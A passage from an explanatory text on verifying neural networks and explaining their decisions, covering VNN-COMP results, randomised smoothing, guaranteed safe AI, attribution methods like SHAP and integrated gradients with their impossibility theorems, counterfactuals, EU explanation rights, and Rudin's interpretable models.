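Ordinary image classifiers can take longer. For another VNN-COMP benchmark, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness checks across six networks trained to make such proofs easier. 2,994 checks were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing time.

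The special training also lowers accuracy. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.5%. Limits on how fast the output can change, such as the Lipschitz limits used in training, involve a similar trade-off.

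### How large the verified networks are

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, but this percentage depends heavily on which problems the organisers and participants chose.

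The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet16 benchmark. Some allowed a change to a single pixel, and others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input values.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention uses more complicated nonlinear functions than the ReLU. The competition's main test of them uses two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, both simplified by the test's designers to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, which allowed changes of 1/255 to the pixel values. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but no other tool confirmed the other 77. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof.

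Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark includes networks that contain transformers and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs can vary. With a small set of possible inputs, fewer neurons can switch between zero and positive values, so the verifier has fewer cases to consider.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to complete language models, although only old ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that tries to prove that the preferred next token of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Covering larger changes would require tighter bounds on how fast the model's internal values can change. Very small changes to those numbers generally do not turn one word into another, so even a successful proof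 gives little assurance about rephrased text.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model in Goodfire's study of neurons, has about 35 billion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as VGGNet16 and 460,000 times as many as the larger of the two small vision transformers. The gap in what researchers can prove is probably wider than the gap in size, because people want guarantees about a language model's answers to any text, not only about tiny changes to one input.

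### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a correct one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can count a claimed proof as wrong only if they have a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN had one.

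Rounding is another problem because many verifiers treat numbers as exact real values, whereas computers run networks with limited precision. An output very close to a boundary can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If AI systems make verifiers much easier to build, as this suggests they may, there is more reason to check verifiers independently. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, verifiers should output a complete proof that a separate program can check.

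### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative that does not examine the network's internals. The version Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 makes a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a probability p of more than one half. The new classifier's label then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

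σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so it is 1.28 for p = 0.9. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the original image from images with other labels, and the original lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations of the noise from that boundary. The image would have to move that far before half of its noisy copies crossed the boundary.

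Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate a safe lower limit from samples. In the table, σ is 0.5, the network gives every sample the same label, and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance that the limit is higher than p.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
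| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 extends the guarantee by only about 55%. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values in a VGGNet16 image by 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.52. Covering that barely visible change would take thousands of runs for a single image, even if every run gave the same answer.

The method works for a network of any architecture, as long as developers have enough computing power to run it that many times. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Strong noise also hides details that the network needs, so a larger guaranteed distance usually means lower accuracy.

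### Undecidability

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite the theorem to argue that verification is impossible in principle, but its proof depends on programs that may run forever.

A fixed network always stops after the same number of steps. On a digital computer, it also has a finite number of possible inputs within any bounded range, so a program could in principle determine whether the network stays within its stated bounds by trying them all. This is hopeless in practice, because even a small colour image with 3,072 values and 256 levels for each allows about 10 to the power of 7,398 inputs. If the inputs were exact real numbers, a ReLU network would still consist of finitely many linear pieces, which a program could examine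 one at a time.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a language model agent can write programs, store data outside the model and run without a time limit. No general method can decide, for every such system, whether it will eventually take a particular action. A developer can avoid this problem by limiting the agent's steps and memory, but checking the limited system may still require far too much computation.

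### Properties without a definition

A verifier could not prove that a model never gives a harmful answer, because that requirement, like the instruction to judge applicants on their ability to repay, is not a formula. Harm depends on what the answer's words mean and what someone does with them.

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP approximates such requirements. It includes classifiers that should recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human or asks for medical advice. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. Verification tools then had to determine whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

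The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced its inputs. Another rewording might fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence. The verifiers fully solved the mathematical problem, but that problem only approximated what the researchers cared about.

Developers can also let a second network define the property to be proved. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can prove that the estimate matches the request, but if the second network misjudges the image, the vehicle appears at the wrong distance even though the proof is valid. A proof that a language model keeps a harmfulness classifier's score low would have the same weakness as the cost model in Safe RLHF.

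### Compact proofs

Understanding a network can reduce the computation needed to prove things about it. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a list. Each list had four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so checking every list would mean running the model about 16.8 million times.

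Suppose a model is explained as attending most to the largest number in a list and copying it to the output. A proof based on this explanation can check how much more strongly the model attends to the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It must then combine the worst results into a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all lists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum performance.

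Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound could measure how faithful an explanation was. If the explanation is wrong about what the model does, the proof can't use it and guarantees an accuracy much lower than the model's real accuracy.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. A proof has to assume that these leftovers all shift the output in the worst direction. If ten leftovers can each shift a score by 0.2, the proof must allow for a shift of 2, although ten independent shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.6. A nearly complete explanation can therefore still produce a useless bound. The researchers suggested settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be guarantees in the same sense. They also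 could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they gained no important new insight into the models from the proofs.

*Evaluating Explanations* cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method, and argues that the method can assess mechanistic explanations from any source. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a related approach, starting with a finding about a model's internals for one input and trying to prove that it holds for all nearby inputs. Both approaches need somebody to find the explanation first, which is the harder task in a large model.

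### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to extend proofs from a network's outputs to their effects in the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

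A warehouse vehicle that can see 10 metres ahead illustrates how the parts fit together. The specification requires it to be able to stop within that distance, and the world model assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A top speed of 8.9 metres per second gives 9.9 metres, so the proof succeeds. But on a wet floor, the brakes might manage only half that deceleration. The vehicle would then need 19.8 metres to stop and could hit something, even though the proof contains no error.

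Critics consider this the most serious weakness, because a proof about the world model does not cover what the model omits. Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen if it allows for enough possibilities. A model that assumed the lower deceleration would protect the vehicle on wet floors too, but would limit its speed to about 6.3 metres per second on every floor. The same caution would be much harder to apply to a system that talks to people, since almost any message could have bad consequences under some assumption. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, says that sound abstractions of physical laws remain difficult to construct.

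A second objection is that nobody can verify the most capable networks. The proposal tries to avoid this problem by checking what a network produces. For example, a large model could write a conventional program to control the vehicle, along with a proof for a much smaller program to check. Nobody would need to explain the large model, since a faulty proof would fail the check. But this works only for tasks that a conventional program can do. The Singapore Consensus notes that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do, so it counts the approach as a form of capability reduction.

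The third difficulty is writing the specification. Engineers can state some important limits precisely, such as those for power grids. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, networks predict how to run a grid, and the properties limit how far those predictions may violate requirements such as safe voltages. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, proving that the property held in 62. No comparable list of quantities exists for manipulation or bad medical advice, and the proposal's supporters would have to supply one before a proof could rule out either.

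By 2026, researchers had combined all three parts for small control systems. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one small network controls a simplified drone, and a second approximates how the drone moves, serving as the world model. The specification requires the controller to keep the drone stable. Two verifiers settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The combined network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and the proofs apply to the approximated drone, not to a real one.

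For more general systems, the work is still mostly a research plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model from experience and build a simpler version that a verifier can analyse. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites methods that measure how far a simplified model differs from the original. A proof could include the measured error as a safety margin, like the lower deceleration in the warehouse, but the margin is reliable only in conditions similar to those where the error was measured.

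## Explaining a decision by its inputs

The usual way to show a refused applicant which of her details counted against her is to give each input a score, called an attribution. Even a proof that the lending network stays within its bounds would not provide this information. Attributions are easy to calculate for the lending network with two weights, because it only adds. If the effect of one input depends on another, there is no single obvious way to divide the output among the inputs, and the main methods divide it differently.

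### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to an input, which is the rate at which the output changes as that input rises and the others stay the same. Backpropagation computes this gradient much as it computes gradients during training. An image has one gradient per pixel. A saliency map shows the size of these gradients as brightness, so a doctor can see which parts of a scan the output is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers in 2013. Developers can also add such gradients to the loss as a penalty.

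A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Suppose a score equals the applicant's income up to 1 and stays at 1 for all higher incomes. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 1, and the gradient there is 0, although she would have scored 0 with no income. SmoothGrad, a 2017 variant, averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input. It would still give 0 here unless the noise lowered the income in some copies below 1.

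### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with cases like this. The method compares the input x with a baseline b, such as a black image or an applicant with no income, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here f is the network's output, j is the input that receives the attribution, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the income example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the applicant's whole score.

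The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real input and for the baseline. However, an input feature x_j that equals its baseline value b_j gets a score of zero, because the factor x_j − b_j is zero. With a black baseline, a black region of an X-ray gets no credit, even if the network bases its diagnosis on that region being dark.

### Local surrogate models

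LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words or hiding parts of an image, and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that sum are the attributions.

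The method needs no access to the network's internals, so an outside auditor can use it. But someone has to decide how to alter the input and how quickly importance should fall with distance. Sheh and Monteath point out that nobody can know where explanations built this way depart from the real system, or by how much, without testing more inputs.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a network, the inputs are the players. They join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. Because the change can depend on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

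φ_j = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j. There are n inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

A network can't normally run with an input missing, so the input has to be replaced with another value. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, usually takes replacement values from the training data and averages the network's outputs.

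The formula needs the output for every possible set of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of sets. Ten inputs have 1,024 sets, 30 have more than a billion, and the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit have about 10^236. Fast exact methods exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for neural networks people generally estimate the values from a sample of sets. For images, they often hide pixels in groups, which gives a value for each group instead of each pixel.

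### Two lending rules with the same scores

Suppose a bank considers whether an applicant's income and repayment history are good. Model A approves her only if both are good, while Model B approves her if either is. Both are good, so both models approve her. An absent factor counts as not good, and approval counts as 1.

| Order in which the factors join | Income's contribution in Model A | Income's contribution in Model B |
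|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 0 | 1 |
| History, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Repayment history also gets 0.5 in both models, by the same reasoning, so the two banks would give the applicant identical explanations. But if she loses her job, Model A refuses her and Model B still approves her.

To compare the other methods on the same example, let x and y stand for income and history, each between 0 and 1. Model A computes xy and Model B computes x + y − xy, which match the original rules when each input is 0 or 1. For the applicant, x and y are both 1, so the gradient for income is 1 in Model A and 0 in Model B. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from the baseline to the applicant's position. Along this path, the gradient for income rises from 0 to 1 in Model A and falls from 1 to 0 in Model B, so the average is 0.5 in both.

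For LIME, the altered copies are the four combinations of present and absent factors. The result depends on how much each missing factor reduces a copy's weight.

| Method | Income's score in Model A | Income's score in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, each missing factor halves a copy's weight | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
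| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output if income is lost | 1 | 0 |

The gradient happens to match the last row exactly, though it would not have matched for the applicant whose score had stopped rising with income. The Shapley value correctly divides the difference between having both factors and having neither, but that doesn't tell somebody worried about her job what she wants to know.

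### The choice of baseline

The two models tie because the applicant is compared with somebody who has neither factor. Comparing her with the bank's whole population of applicants gives different results for the two models. Suppose half of the applicants have a good income and, independently, half have a good history. Model A approves a quarter of them, which leaves 0.75 to divide, so each factor gets 0.375. Model B approves three quarters, which leaves 0.25, so each factor gets 0.125.

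Another choice of baseline can be worse. If the baseline is one person with a good income and a poor history, the explanation for Model A gives all the credit to the applicant's history and none to her income, because the two people's incomes are equally good. But Model A would refuse her if she lost her income. All of these explanations are mathematically correct, so a bank could play down a factor by choosing the baseline.

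When inputs are correlated, the bank must also choose whether to fill in a missing input without regard to the others or with values that are likely given the others. In the earlier lending records, the postcode figure was always twice the income figure. If a network uses only income, the second approach still gives the postcode half of the credit despite its zero weight, because knowing the postcode reveals the income. Merrick and Taly, and Janzing and colleagues, published examples of this problem in 2020. The first approach avoids it, but runs the network on combinations of inputs that never occur. Slack and colleagues showed in the same year that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate.

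### The impossibility theorems

A better baseline can fix a particular example, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that no baseline fixes the problem in general. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

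The theorem also requires the class of models to be rich enough to include ones that behave near the applicant in whichever way the user is asking about, and consist of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement. The input must vary over a continuous range, though a similar proof would work for an input with more than a few separate values. Part of the baseline must also lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood. The yes-or-no factors of Models A and B are too simple to meet these conditions, so that example illustrates the problem but isn't covered by the theorem.

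The proof is easiest to follow with one input. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), where f is the model's score. In one model, the score equals income, so the attribution is 1 and a small raise would increase her score. In another, the score rises from 0 to 1.2 at an income of 0.8, then falls to 1 at an income of 1. The attribution is still 1, but a small raise would lower her score. Changing a model's scores only at incomes far from hers can produce any attribution without affecting how the score responds to small changes in her income. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

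Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test. A user looks only at the attributions and tries to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. For every possible way of reading the attributions,

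specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that changing the input would have no effect. People still draw these conclusions. For example, a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials treated entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

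A worst-case theorem leaves open the possibility that attributions usually work. Another of the paper's results suggests that problems also arise in the average case, even for simple models. One example is the model ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

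The researchers also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. For 20 test examples per network, they moved an input up or down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this counts less against the methods than it seems to, because the test covered single pixels and people usually ask about regions.

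The theorem does not apply to every use of attributions. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, all the methods recover its behaviour. A plain gradient is also reliable for small enough changes to the input. A user who knows more about the training data or the learning algorithm may also be able to rule out the models the theorem relies on. Separately, Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that attributions which vary smoothly with the input can fail near a decision boundary, where the best advice to an applicant may suddenly reverse.

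Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether ten pixels of a watermark matter, a user can vary them at random and watch the output. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By comparison, SHAP with the researchers' settings for tabular data takes about 50,000 runs for one applicant. However, the number of runs the direct approach needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

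### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers had doubts about saliency maps well before these theorems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working backwards from the output layer. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values as it works back through the network, hardly did. They showed the outlines of objects, much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. A theoretical paper by Nie, Zhang and Patel in the same year explained that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the network has decided. Doctors or engineers who judged these maps by eye could easily have preferred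 them, since a crisp outline of a tumour looks more convincing than a speckled patch.

Passing the check is weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that uninformative maps can score highly on it. They also showed that randomising only the later layers preserves much of the earlier computation, so even a good map may not change completely.

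Later evaluations were more relevant to users' needs. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on known spurious signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also indicated that a network relied on a spurious signal when it did not. A hospital that suspects its network relies on ink marks in skin photographs could therefore use a saliency map to investigate, but a map that shows nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that the network ignores other spurious signals.

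### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know what would have got her approved more than how much each input contributed to her score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision, such as "approved if income were 3,000 higher". A program finds one by searching for the input closest to the original that gets the desired result.

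Counterfactuals distinguish the two lending rules, which Shapley values could not do. Model A would reverse its approval if the applicant lost either factor, and Model B only if she lost both. Anyone with access to the model can also check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered input.

Usually, more than one change to the inputs would reverse a decision. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to 1.5 times their years of clean repayments, and approves those who score at least 40. An applicant with an income of 34,000 and two years of clean repayments scores 37. The table shows three changes that would each bring her score to exactly 40. Which one is smallest depends on how much income the bank treats as equivalent to a year of clean repayments.

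| Change | Size in years, if 1,000 of income equals one year | Size in years, if 2,000 of income equals one year |
|---|---|---|
| Income 3,000 higher | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two more years of clean repayments | 2 | 2 |
| Income 1,500 higher and one more year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Mathematics can't determine that exchange rate. The applicant might be unable to get a raise but willing to wait, and the bank may not know this. A program can offer several options or exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. How the applicant makes the change also matters. If she earns 3,000 more by changing jobs, and the bank counts time with an employer, her score may still be too low.

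Underspecification creates a different sort of non-uniqueness. In the earlier example, three lending networks that fitted the records perfectly scored an applicant with an income of 1 and a postcode figure of 0 at 0.92, 0.56 and 0.2. If approval requires a score of 1, she needs an extra 0.09, 0.79 or 4 of income, depending on which weights training happened to start from. Each answer is correct for its own network, but the bank may replace that network before she reapplies, and then earning the extra income would not guarantee her the loan.

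Sheh and Monteath treat how much an attribute would have to change to alter a decision as a question about the system's decision boundaries, and warn that the full answer can be very complex. A single counterfactual gives one point across the boundary, but doesn't describe the rest of the boundary or show that the original grounds for refusal were acceptable.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

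Even an accurate explanation may not help people make better decisions. In a meta-analysis of controlled studies, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with an AI system that explained its predictions than they did alone, but no better than people who saw the predictions without explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled a larger set of experiments. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

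One likely reason is that explanations can persuade people without helping them recognise the system's mistakes. In experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

This also makes improvements in accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is right 80% of the time, and a loan officer accepts 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. She is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. If explanations raise both rates to 90%, her accuracy rises to 74%. Accepting everything would raise it to 80%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked, although they had not helped her recognize when the system was wrong.

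These averages cover very different tasks and kinds of explanation, and many of the experiments used crowdworkers instead of experienced professionals, so an explanation may well help in a particular setting. But the evidence counts against assuming that it will. Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black-box models with explanations added.

### What European law requires

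People can also need an explanation to challenge a decision. In the leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as too great a risk. According to the judgment, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the company had reached her score. The loan example shows how little such a statement can convey, since both factors have equal weight in Model A and in Model B.

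The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought that this customer should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the answer.

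The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that companies must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, quotes the ruling as also requiring the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people have a right to an explanation but not to the algorithm. Where a company claims a trade secret, closed proceedings can deal with the disputed information. The judgment also suggests it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

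The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. A bank that reported Shapley values would give a correct calculation about its model, but might still leave out the procedure that combined the factors. The ruling does not prescribe a technical method, so courts and regulators will have to decide such cases.

The European Union's AI Act adds a separate right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness, but not those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety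 or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other European law does not already provide it.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants these explanations to help people recognise and challenge violations of their rights. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for details such as the system's purpose and the specific personal data used. The article itself does not list these details.

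It is unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the original date, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

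The Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In the meantime, the GDPR right still applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. That right may not cover a refusal by a loan officer who considers a score as one factor, but Article 86 would cover some of those cases.

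## Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, argues that no explanation of a black box can be good enough. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what the black box does. If the imitation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, but if it sometimes differs, people can't trust the explanation and so can't trust the black box either.

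### How far the argument holds

The first half of the argument holds for an explanation of a whole model. If a short list of rules gave every applicant the same result as a bank's network, the bank could use the rules instead, and they would be a faithful explanation because they would be making the decisions. But the argument doesn't cover an explanation of a single decision. "Approved if income were 3,000 higher" can be exactly true of one applicant, but a bank couldn't use it to decide every application. An exact explanation of the whole network might also be as long as the network, in which case replacing the network with it would gain nothing.

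Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. A bank could run both models on each applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree. But two models can also agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a fairly accurate imitation might produce the explanation that a man is "predicted to be arrested because he is black", although the original model never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American bail and parole decisions. ProPublica built a linear model of the score and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

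A partial explanation can still help somebody looking for faults, because one true statement about a network can be enough to show that something is wrong with it. Zech and colleagues noticed that a network was using the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin says that even an explained black box would have revealed this. She may be too generous to explanations, which did badly when Adebayo and colleagues tested them on spurious signals that users didn't know to look for. The refused applicant needs more than one true statement. She wants the actual grounds for her refusal, so Rudin's objection is much stronger in her case.

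The bank could also replace the network with the imitation. If the network's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time and the imitation agrees with 90% of them, the imitation is right between 70% and 90% of the time. Whether the bank should switch depends largely on where in that range the imitation's accuracy falls.

### Simple models for decisions about people

Rudin's best-known example predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

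- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anybody with more than three prior offences

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two models have similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

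With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. If three rules misclassify 34% of cases and a fourth would reduce this to 33.5%, the totals of error plus 0.01 per rule are 0.370 and 0.375, so the algorithm keeps three. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without trying them, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

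A short model reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If each answer has a 1% chance of a typing error, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one, compared with 3% for a form with three. People can also see rules they might object to, such as one predicting that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, whatever his record. Judges can see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

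Point systems are another readable form. One that Rudin describes gives a point for being 18 to 24 at release and another for having at least two prior arrests, along with a few other items. A score of s corresponds to a risk of arrest within three years of

1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, for a risk of 73.1%.

In credit, the main evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which FICO, the credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, in which each input contributes a separate amount to the score, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on this data.

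Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators, and it covers only a few datasets. Equally accurate models also aren't necessarily very accurate, and they can make different decisions. Two models that are each correct for 70% of defendants could disagree on up to 60% of them.

Readability can sometimes improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But she told Scallan (2026) in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* that power engineers could read the simple models and help correct both the models and the data, and that the simple models then did much better than the black boxes had.

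### Rashomon sets

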